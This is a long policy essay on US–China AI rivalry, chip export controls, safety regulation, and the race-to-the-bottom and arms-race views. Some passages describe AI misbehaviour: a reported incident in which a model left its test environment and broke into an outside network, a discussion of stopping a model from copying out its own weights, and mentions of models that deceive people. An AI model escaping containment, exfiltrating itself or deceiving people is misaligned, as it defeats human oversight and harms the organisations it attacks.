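Amodei proposes a law that includes both security and safety rules. Outside experts would have to test powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. The government could block an unsafe release, and developers would have to guard their models' weights. Chatham House recommends checking who uses advanced models through the cloud and limiting what they can ask. It wants these checks mainly to restrict adversaries, but they could also help catch domestic criminals.

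Security powers can improve safety only if the law lets officials use them against domestic dangers and officials want to do so. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is weak support for this. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the order as the blocking power Amodei had endorsed days earlier, but he wanted that power limited to his four dangers and protected from political favoritism. The Commerce Department instead used an export law that required it to identify a foreign threat.

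Security expertise carries over to safety more easily. AISI's hacking tests help companies estimate how long they may have to prepare before criminals get similar tools, and its staff study how models work inside. But a specialist in cyberattacks may not be able to tell whether a chatbot is harming a lonely teenager.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that security thinking can lower safety standards. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a risk limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr had worked on the atomic bomb and developed his methods during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies instead use a supposed race with China to justify putting unreliable models into military systems, where an enemy could exploit their faults. The argument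 mainly concerns military and other critical systems, so it offers little evidence on whether chip controls weaken protections for consumers.

### Where security gets in the way of safety

Secrecy can keep out the people most likely to find a fault. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers can study open models instead, but those are months behind closed ones. A developer can also invite reviewers without giving them a copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Unless a law guarantees access, reviewers depend on the company they are checking to grant it.

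Nationality rules can shut out a developer's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the June order locked most engineers at these laboratories out of their employers' best models. Their conclusion overstates the effect, because many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules exempt. The government can reduce the harm by exempting employees, as it did two weeks after the order.

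Restrictions on American technology may also push other countries toward Chinese models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's open Qwen models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models made up less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

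Price probably explains much of this growth. In AISI's tests, the same simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. K2-Think also came out in 2025, so the June order cannot have caused that choice. Still, Chatham House warns that Washington's unpredictability gives even friendly governments a reason not to rely on American AI.

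Such a switch can reduce safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. The United States could offer its own open models, but users can remove the safeguards from those too. Ergo gives foreign governments an American option, though it is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

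The effect on cooperation between the United States and China is harder to measure. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely and crowds out efforts to treat AI as a threat to all of humanity. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side would be too tempted to break it. Amodei was also skeptical in 2025. As he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when American delegations raised AI safety, and he thought only very strong evidence of a shared danger would change that. Neither he nor Aschenbrenner could show how much distrust over export controls contributed to the lack of cooperation.

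Governments can keep chip controls and still share safety methods. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* to an aggressively adversarial framing. Accident reports are harder to share, because an account of how a model escaped its controls may also reveal what the model can do and how its developer guards it.

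### A stolen model and a faulty model

Suppose a law requires a developer to guard a powerful model's weights well enough to stop a criminal gang. In one case a gang tries to steal the model, and in the other nobody does, but the model is faulty.

| Case | Harm | Can the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The gang removes the safeguards and attacks hospitals | Yes, until a comparable open model appears |
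| Theft | A rival developer buys the stolen weights and improves its own models | Yes |
| Theft | The gang gives up and attacks with an open model | No |
| Fault | The model escapes a test and breaks into another company's network | Partly |
| Fault | The model gives a patient dangerous medical advice | No |
| Fault | The model rejects job applicants because of their age | No |

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a model found new software flaws, left its test environment and broke into an outside network. Limiting how much data can leave the developer's machines might stop such a model from copying its own weights elsewhere, but it would not necessarily stop an attack, because the commands needed to break into a network can be very short.

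Someone has to test the model's medical advice and hiring decisions to catch the other faults, and someone must have the power to make the developer correct them. Strong security for the model's weights can make a later correction more effective, because the developer cannot correct a stolen copy.

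## What the pattern implies for the race-to-the-bottom view

The public depends on safety rules for protection that security rules cannot give. On the race-to-the-bottom view, governments loosen safety rules because they are competing with each other. In the older version of the theory, they fear that companies will move elsewhere, and in the AI version, they fear falling behind other countries.

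### Competition for companies that can move

The older form of the race-to-the-bottom view comes from American corporate law. A company can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any U.S. state and still do business in all the others. States earn money from charters, and in 1974 the legal scholar William Cary described them as competing for this business in a race for the bottom led by Delaware, whose rules favor managers.

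The theory applies only if companies can move cheaply and governments want to attract them. One state relaxes a rule, companies move there, and a second state relaxes its own rule to win them back. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) describes how each state chooses its laws in light of other states' laws, and how its choice then influences theirs. Companies may not have to move, because a credible threat to leave can have the same effect.

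Scholars still disagree about the original case, the competition among US states for corporate charters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) argues that such competition can produce only deregulation. Others doubt that there is much competition, because most companies that don't choose Delaware stay in their home state.

A company can move its charter with some paperwork, but moving a data center is extremely expensive. AI companies still threaten to leave. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might pull out of the EU, and 43 percent of British founders in one survey said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders can consider a move without committing to it, so the survey is weak evidence of how many would go.

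In the AI version of the race to the bottom, the United States and China each fear that their own leading developers will fall behind. They are not trying to attract each other's developers, so the race does not depend on anyone relocating. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) modeled such a race and found that if supremacy is achievable soon, developers who ignore safety win, at a cost to society. Under many other conditions, private and public interests did not conflict, and regulation could have unintended effects.

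The two forms require different evidence. In the older form, governments respond to each other's rules. In the AI form, a government may loosen its rules because its rival's models have improved, even while the rival is tightening its own rules.

### How a large market can raise standards

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose strict limits on car emissions spread to much of the country. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) explains that a manufacturer that has to meet a large market's standards to sell there would rather make one version of its product than two. It also gains if less prepared competitors at home have to meet the same standard, so it may join environmentalists in supporting stricter domestic rules.

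The effect depends on what compliance costs. The EU used access to its market to get Canada, and to a lesser extent the United States, to strengthen their rules on trapping animals for fur. But when the EU banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its rules and lost the sales, because changing American beef production would have cost much more than changing trapping practices.

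*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with the effect among developing countries that export cars and car parts to stricter markets. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at the overall cost of American states' pollution rules from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. Both findings can hold, because a state can lead on car rules without leading on other rules.

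The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. Companies may apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, and other governments may copy the rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted both for parts of the EU's planned AI Act. They expected companies to extend EU standards abroad where the European market was too valuable to leave and a separate version would be expensive to build. They thought this was likely for medical devices but less likely for credit scoring, because its markets are more regional.

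The EU has since delayed the high-risk rules that much of this forecast relied on, so companies have had less reason to redesign the products they cover. Its rules for general-purpose models did take effect, however. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarizes Bradford's argument that American companies must obey such rules to operate abroad, whatever Trump does at home.

Stricter rules are not always better. The Cato Institute (2021) argued that California's disclosure rules for cleaning products already served as a national standard, and that New York's proposed additions would raise costs for little or no benefit.

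### Products and production processes

A government can refuse to import a car that pollutes too much, but it has less influence over how a foreign factory operates. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed that steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one, so buyers give the producer no reason to adopt stricter foreign rules. The cleaner steelmaker just has higher costs. Theory therefore predicts that competition will weaken rules on production more than rules on products.

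Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* tested this on 17 environmental standards in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005.

| Kind of standard | Example | Changes that tightened it | Changes that loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Lead in petrol | 550 | 19 |
| Production process | Metals in factory wastewater | 229 | 24 |
| Unrelated to trade | Motorway noise | 86 | 10 |

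Even the rules on production nearly always tightened. The count somewhat overstates tightening because it includes each country's first standard. It also overstates loosening, since 16 of the 19 looser product standards reflected a new way of testing cars. Holzinger and Sommerer found no link between a country's openness to trade and stricter standards. They attribute the tightening mainly to EU law and international agreements, which stop members from undercutting each other. The United States and China have no comparable body above them.

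A requirement to label AI-generated video regulates a product, while a limit on how fast a company may train more capable models regulates production, and users cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer obeyed such a limit. Europe partly avoids this problem by making developers evaluate and document their models as a condition of selling them there. This does not work for a model that a foreign company uses only in its own research, so a country that limits such research at home can't rely on its market to make rivals follow.

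### Abiri's case against the sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that states are giving up safety rules for an advantage they won't get, and that this leaves all of them more vulnerable. He attacks three assumptions behind the policy:

- Durable lead: a period of faster development gives a country a lasting advantage.
- Low drag: safety rules slow development enough to matter. (The name is confusing, because the assumption is that the rules cause a lot of drag.)
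- Net strategic benefit: being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri argues against a durable lead by citing the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted over ten times as much private investment. He attributes this to cheaper computing, openly released models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

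Defenders of lighter rules can use the same evidence to argue that if the lead is only three months, a rule that delays American models by three months would erase it. Abiri answers that such a short lead is not worth permanent risks. That depends largely on whether a small lead can grow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that it could, because advanced AI may help to improve itself. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave countries that followed them a lasting advantage. Those technologies did not improve themselves, so the comparison does not settle whether a small lead in AI could grow.

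Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows development comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40 percent faster than usual. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but they do not compare good regulation with having no review. Abiri also presents a survey of investors who wanted clear rules as early evidence about AI, but the survey was about digital assets.

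Some of his own evidence supports the opposite view. He reports that China's security assessment held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months, and that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He uses Ernie Bot to show that China is not a regulatory "wild west", but the case also shows that a safety review can delay a model by more than the current American lead. Later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so Ernie Bot's delay may have happened because the procedure was new.

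He argues that deregulation brings no net strategic benefit. In the near term, he expects it to remove labeling, disclosure and liability rules that help limit disinformation. Within a few years, weaker checks on models could help more people make biological weapons. Later, a race could produce systems that nobody controls. Because AI spreads quickly, adversaries would soon have the same dangerous tools. His argument is a good reason to keep rules against those dangers, but it has little bearing on the hiring and lending protections that American agencies withdrew.

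### The case for lighter rules

Defenders of lighter regulation reply that democracies need to build the most advanced AI before authoritarian governments build it and use it to entrench surveillance and repression. Some add that researchers can't learn to make advanced models safe without access to them, so rules that slow development also slow safety research. Abiri answers that researchers already have access to models that deceive people and still struggle to fix them. He also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on strict precautions for genetic engineering and then continued their work.

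The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* accepts that AI needs some regulation but objects to leaving it to the states. It counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, of which about 11 percent became law. It argues that some states would cut their rules to attract investment, while others would extract political favors by taking advantage of data centers that cannot move. The article thus uses the race to the bottom to argue for one national policy. But a national policy protects people only if it includes its own protections, and Congress has put more effort into blocking state laws than into replacing them.

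### Not all standards are falling

The broadest version of the theory, that competition lowers all standards, is wrong. American states, the EU, China and South Korea have all tightened some safety rules since 2025, though Japan chose a light-touch law in May 2025, according to IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*.

American states have also begun to build a system of outside evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists three such laws from 2026 besides Illinois's audit requirement. California will certify evaluators but doesn't make companies use them, Connecticut is starting a pilot program, and Virginia is studying the idea.

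### Do rules that burden home developers fall?

A narrower version of the view is that competition lowers the standards that slow a country's own developers. This follows from the relative-burden model and fits much of the record, but the state laws on frontier models seem to count against it. Its defenders can say that those laws burden developers little. The table compares some rules and proposals.

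| Burden on home frontier developers | Failed or loosened | Passed or survived |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | California's SB 1047; the draft order for a 90-day federal review | China's registration of public chatbots, at least at first |
| Light | Federal advice on AI in hiring and credit | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; the federal law on sexual deepfakes |

The narrower version explains the two American proposals in the top row well. China's registration system is a counterexample, unless its value for political control outweighed the burden. The federal advice hardly slowed frontier research, so its loss needs another explanation, though it does not contradict this version.

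This version becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders judge a rule's burden by whether the rule survives. They could call a rule's burden light if it survived and heavy if it failed, so no law could count against their view. To avoid this, someone has to estimate the burden before the vote, for example in weeks of delay or as a share of a developer's spending. If this version is right, rules with high estimates should fail more often than rules with low ones.

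The claim can also become untestable if its defenders say that every new law would have been stricter without the rivalry. Vogel and Kagan describe a similar problem in environmental policy, where standards rose but fear of foreign competition may have kept them from rising further. Nobody can observe what law a legislature would have passed without a rival. Drafts help a little, because they show what legislators removed and sometimes why. Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, for instance, did not include China.

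A federal law requiring approval before release would count against the narrower version if independent analysts had estimated beforehand that it would delay releases by several months, Congress passed it mainly to protect the public, and officials enforced it while China remained close behind. One such law might be an exception, but several would show that the burden on domestic developers does not decide which rules survive.

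### Did governments loosen rules because rivals did?

The strictest version of the race-to-the-bottom view requires that one government loosens its safety rules and another loosens its own in response. The timing has to fit, and there should be some sign that the first government's decision influenced the second's.

China eased its draft chatbot rules in July 2023, but the United States had not loosened its own rules beforehand, and it introduced its reporting requirement that October. In 2025, according to Linklaters' *Tech Legal Outlook 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025), China's legislative agenda moved away from a comprehensive AI law toward rules promoting "healthy development". This shift followed Trump's revocation of Biden's order, so its timing fits the race-to-the-bottom view better. But China tightened its labeling rules the same year, and there is no known evidence that Trump's decision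 influenced the agenda.

American officials have reacted to what they believed about China's rules. A week after Trump revoked Biden's order, his adviser David Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But China had required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. If officials' belief that China was lax influenced the decision, the United States loosened its rules in response to Chinese rules that were stricter than they thought.

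Sources explain the changes in Europe differently. The Heinrich Böll Foundation traces the EU's campaign to simplify its rules to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, which warned that Europe was losing the innovation race to the United States and China. That fear of falling behind would exist even if both rivals had strict rules. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, attributes the proposed delay to American pressure and Chinese competition. The law firm Jones Walker sees the delay mainly as an implementation issue.

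The United States did put pressure on its allies. RANE's *The Future of AI Regulation Under the West's New Leadership* (2025) describes Vice President Vance urging allies in Paris to put innovation ahead of regulation. But a government that gives in to a powerful ally is not necessarily competing with it. Britain may fit the race-to-the-bottom view best. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill while seeking to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. But the delay did not weaken any existing rule.

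In the clearest case of one government following another, the rules became stricter. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as California's SB 53, with some stronger provisions. However, New York's legislators copied California's law without any market forcing them to.

Internal documents, or a delay that other explanations do not fit, could provide better evidence that one government loosens its safety rules because another has. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems are due to start in December 2027. If the technical standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again after the United States loosens its rules further, missing standards will no longer explain the delay.

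## What the pattern implies for the arms-race view

The race-to-the-bottom view is about looser safety rules, while people who see an arms race usually point to the chip controls and other security rules that have tightened since 2022. These security rules are weak evidence of an arms race because they slow a rival down, whereas states in an arms race build up their own forces.

### What counts as an arms race

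The strategist Colin Gray wrote in 1971 that an arms race involves two or more parties that see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their weapons rapidly, and plan their forces with each other in mind. In 1998 Barry Buzan and Eric Herring placed arms races at one extreme of a range, with states that just maintain their forces at the other. They also stressed that states buy weapons for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as jobs at home or new technology.

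*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a stricter definition, which Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. An arms race requires that the military spending of at least two states grow abnormally fast because of the military competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25 percent.

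The political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether arming is a good decision. A state may be right to arm even if its rival responds, or it may be safer with restraint or an arms control treaty. So even if AI competition is an arms race, that doesn't settle whether a country should try to win it.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races between the world wars with an equation:

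dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is one state's armaments, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is how fast x changes.

- **ky** is the reaction to the rival. The more weapons the rival has, the faster the state arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts.
- **ax** is the burden. The more weapons the state already has, the more it resists paying for others.
- **g** is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make the state arm even if neither side had any weapons.

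The rival follows an equation of the same form. If the two states are identical and a is larger than k, both stop arming at g/(a − k). With a = 1 and g = 1, they stop at 2 if k is 0.5 and at 10 if k is 0.9. If k is at least as large as a, they never stop.

The equation can also describe trade controls. Let x be the strictness of US controls on China and y the strictness of Chinese controls on the United States. Then ky is retaliation, ax is pressure from home companies that lose sales, and g covers every motive unrelated to the other side's controls, including domestic politics. A spiral requires strong reactions on both sides. The equation leaves out bargaining, so it cannot represent a truce.

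### The security dilemma

One state's attempt to make itself safer can make another less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this security dilemma in a 1978 article. As Glaser pointed out, weakening a hostile rival is not obviously bad, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both states end up poorer or in more danger.

Rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors and weapons, are an example. China refines nearly 90 percent of the world's supply. In July 2025, to depend less on China, the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only active American rare-earth mine. That step was defensive, but it also weakened China's leverage. In June 2026 China barred exporters from sending the company goods with both civilian and military uses (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms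 in ‘calibrated’ response*).

The chip controls fit the security dilemma less well, because the harm to the other side in such a dilemma is typically a side effect. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese officials who think the controls are meant to hold China back are therefore correct. American officials may consider that aim defensive, but better communication would not remove the conflict.

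In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that talk of a race can itself create a security dilemma, in which each government treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and invests more in response.

### Build-up and denial

Fast growth in military AI would be better evidence of an arms race than export controls are. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That estimate is old, and the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request of $13.4 billion for autonomous systems is not comparable because it includes many drones.

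Total military spending is mixed evidence of an arms race. China's announced military budget grew 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. In January 2026 Trump called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget for 2027, up from about $1 trillion. That increase would far exceed the threshold, but only on one side, and most of the money would not go to AI.

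Governments can deny technology to a rival during an arms race. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc while they built nuclear weapons. But a government might impose the same controls without any arms build-up, so the controls alone don't show that one is happening.

Economic warfare, the use of trade and finance to weaken or pressure an adversary, describes the pattern more closely than an arms race does. China's Foreign Ministry called the November 2026 chip rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Strictly speaking, coercion means imposing a penalty and offering to lift it in return for a concession. The American controls of October 2022 came with no such offer and were meant to deny China the chips whatever it did. China's mineral controls are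 closer to coercion, since Beijing has suspended some of them as part of a deal. Washington has also bargained with some of its controls since 2025, so the distinction has become less clear.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 why some states can do this effectively. Much of the world economy depends on a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can monitor the people who use it or cut them off. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging network for banks, which cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

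In AI, the United States has power over chip design and some chipmaking tools. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and about 80 percent of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). American license applications must list remote users, which is an example of monitoring, and the mineral bans are an example of cutting a rival off.

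Under this theory, each state uses the hubs it controls, which explains why China has answered chip controls with mineral controls. The arms-race view does not explain this. The theory also suggests that the targets will look for ways around the hubs, so a government that often uses a chokepoint risks losing it. China has pushed its data centers toward domestic chips, and the US government has bought shares in two rare-earth companies.

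Other countries are reacting too, with more of them trying to develop their own AI capabilities and chokepoints (Chatham House, 2026). According to *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, full independence is unrealistic for nearly all of them, so they mainly have to choose which dependencies they can manage.

### US controls and Chinese replies

| Date | Step | Likely trigger |
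|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Fear of Chinese military uses |
| May 2023 | China bars key infrastructure operators from buying Micron's memory chips | Probably US controls; officially network security |
| July 2023 | China announces licenses for gallium and germanium | Probably US and allied chip controls |
| October 2023 | US tightens chip thresholds | Nvidia's redesigned chips |
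| October 2023 | China announces graphite licenses three days later | Probably the US thresholds |
| December 2024 | US blacklists 140 more companies | Gaps in earlier controls |
| December 2024 | China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US a day later | The US blacklisting |
| April 2025 | China requires licenses for seven rare earths | US tariffs |
| May–July 2025 | US halts sales of chip-design software to China, then resumes them | Slow Chinese rare-earth exports, then a deal |
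| September 2025 | China tells large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip | Self-reliance; anger at Lutnick |
| September 2025 | US extends blacklist to subsidiaries | Evasion through subsidiaries |
| October 2025 | China announces much wider rare-earth controls ten days later | Probably the US subsidiary rule; leverage before a summit |
| November 2025 | Both sides suspend several controls | Truce |
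| June 2026 | Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and others to a list of Chinese military companies | Suspected military ties |
| June 2026 | China restricts exports to ten US companies two weeks later | The Pentagon list |
| November 2026 | US requires licenses for chips behind large-scale rentals to Chinese companies | Evasion; domestic politics |
| November 2026 | China extends its suspension of the mineral ban | Truce |

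China took most of its steps in response to American ones. In June 2026, its Commerce Ministry described its controls as "in response to" the Pentagon list, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026). In other cases the ministry cited national security, and the main evidence of a link to American steps is timing.

China's ban on buying an Nvidia chip has more of a domestic explanation. China already wanted its companies to use domestic chips when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World recounts that the remark angered officials in a country that remembers the forced opium trade, and they soon steered developers away from the H20.

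Few of the American steps were responses to Chinese controls. The clearest exception is the halt in sales of chip-design software. In October 2023 Washington was responding mainly to Nvidia's redesigned chips. The November 2026 rule closed another gap, and its timing partly reflected American politics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the rule came shortly after the Republicans' midterm defeat and was the first policy response to the scandal in which Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Morrison Foerster adds that people expected Congress to examine chip smuggling closely. The scandal explains little of the rule's content, since companies had long been waiting for such a rule.

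In Richardson's terms, k appears larger for China than for the United States, while g explains much of the American tightening. A dozen or so events are too few to estimate either number.

Until October 2025 the sequence looked like a spiral. China first required licenses for two metals, then banned sales of three to the United States. It then announced controls on products with even traces of Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called these controls China's strictest yet. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Weeks later he and Xi agreed to a truce, and both governments suspended their newest controls.

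China has retaliated more cautiously since. In June 2026 it also banned government purchases from 46 American companies, including arms makers that US law already bars from selling weapons to China. Hu Xinyue, one of the analysts Kok interviewed, noted that Beijing had spared Nvidia. The controls were also largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*.

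The November 2026 rule was a much bigger blow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 without settling their disputes over chips.

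China could then have retaliated by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on November 27, but it extended the suspension three days earlier. Xi has domestic reasons to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Huang's return to Nvidia, which followed lobbying by Trump, may also have encouraged Beijing, although The Straits Times found no evidence that the two were connected. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further.

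### Secrecy and radiation in the early Cold War

During the nuclear arms race, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) combined strict secrecy with weak protection for the public. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to control nuclear technology. The same law made information about designing weapons and producing plutonium secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist discovered it. The AEC also set the radiation limits for its own weapons plants, so it had little outside supervision.

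Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for bombs. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, workers there deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. That was hundreds of times as much iodine as later escaped in the Three Mile Island accident. People living downwind learned of the experiment only in 1986, after the government released thousands of documents.

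The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the only buyer of American uranium but left safety in the mines largely to the states, and many miners later died of lung cancer. Some secrecy had little to do with the Soviet Union. In 1947 an AEC official ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments if releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

The comparison with AI partly holds. Fear of a rival gave officials a reason to hurry and keep secrets, and the secrecy kept outsiders from checking the dangers. The Trump administration's secret framework for testing models creates a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because the public cannot judge whether the tests are adequate.

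The comparison fails in several ways. The AEC's harms came from making weapons, often in government-owned plants, while many of the harms that AI safety rules address come from commercial products. Chatbot users can publish the mistakes they see, but people near Hanford could not see or smell the iodine. Making nuclear weapons faster also added directly to American military power, whereas dropping a bias check for hiring software adds almost nothing to it.

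The nuclear build-up was also clear from warhead counts. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, while the Soviet Union went from about five to about 1,600. AI has no comparable count of weapons. Tight security and loose safety can accompany an arms race, as they did in the nuclear case. But the rules on Chinese car software and American self-driving cars show the same combination in a consumer industry, so the combination can't show whether an arms race is under way.

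### Critics of the label

Scharre objects to the arms-race view mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He accepts that the United States and China are military competitors with roughly comparable capabilities, but thinks military AI spending was too low for an arms race. He still sees a danger that armed forces will skip tests because they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, so deadly haste can occur even without a foreign rival.

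A study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU suggests calling the competition a "geopolitical innovation race". In their summary of it, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens*, give four reasons:

- Both sides can gain from AI, although governments often write as if only one can win.
- Companies and universities take part in networks that cross borders, while the arms-race image treats each state as a single actor.
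- Governments want wealth and status as well as security.
- They mostly describe AI as a key technology for society and the economy, and only occasionally as a weapon.

Most of the papers the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before the main chip controls. Strategy papers also show how governments present their aims, which may differ from how they act. Schmid and her co-authors themselves note that the American state and industry have become more closely entwined since 2025.

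Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disputed the more specific claim that the two countries are racing toward AI that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepts that they compete, but thinks the story of such a race could bring one about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a later paper he co-wrote, traces how technology companies promoted the story through newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The story suits these companies, which is a reason to check it but does not make it false.

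Arbel and Tokson think the race has no finish line. An advance by the leader can also help its rival. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and manufacturing experience. This exception matters for chip controls, which target the part of AI that is hardest to copy.

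*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even people who expect superintelligent AI to let one state dominate the other have reason to avoid a race. That prospect would give the state that is behind a strong motive to attack first, and it would give both states a motive to neglect control of their own systems.

### The case for the label

Defenders of the label can start from Gray's definition, which has no spending threshold and counts better weapons as well as more of them. Models that can break into computer networks can be used as weapons, and both armed forces are developing autonomous drones. Private spending may matter too. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects that the leading AI companies compete for profit and are not building weapons, but an army can use a commercial model or data center whatever the company's motive for building it.

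American officials also act on the belief that they are in a race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that speed wins. If Chinese commanders plan the same way, each side will increasingly shape its forces in response to the other's, as Gray's definition requires.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. In June he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026), but talks do not limit anyone's weapons. The lack of a treaty is weak evidence that the rivalry is an arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties during theirs.

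These arguments are reasonable for autonomous weapons and military hacking. They are much weaker for AI as a whole, which includes customer service and hiring software, and the arms-race label is misleading when people use it to argue against rules for such products. In the military, an arms race would make hasty testing more likely, and an unreliable weapon can endanger the side that uses it.
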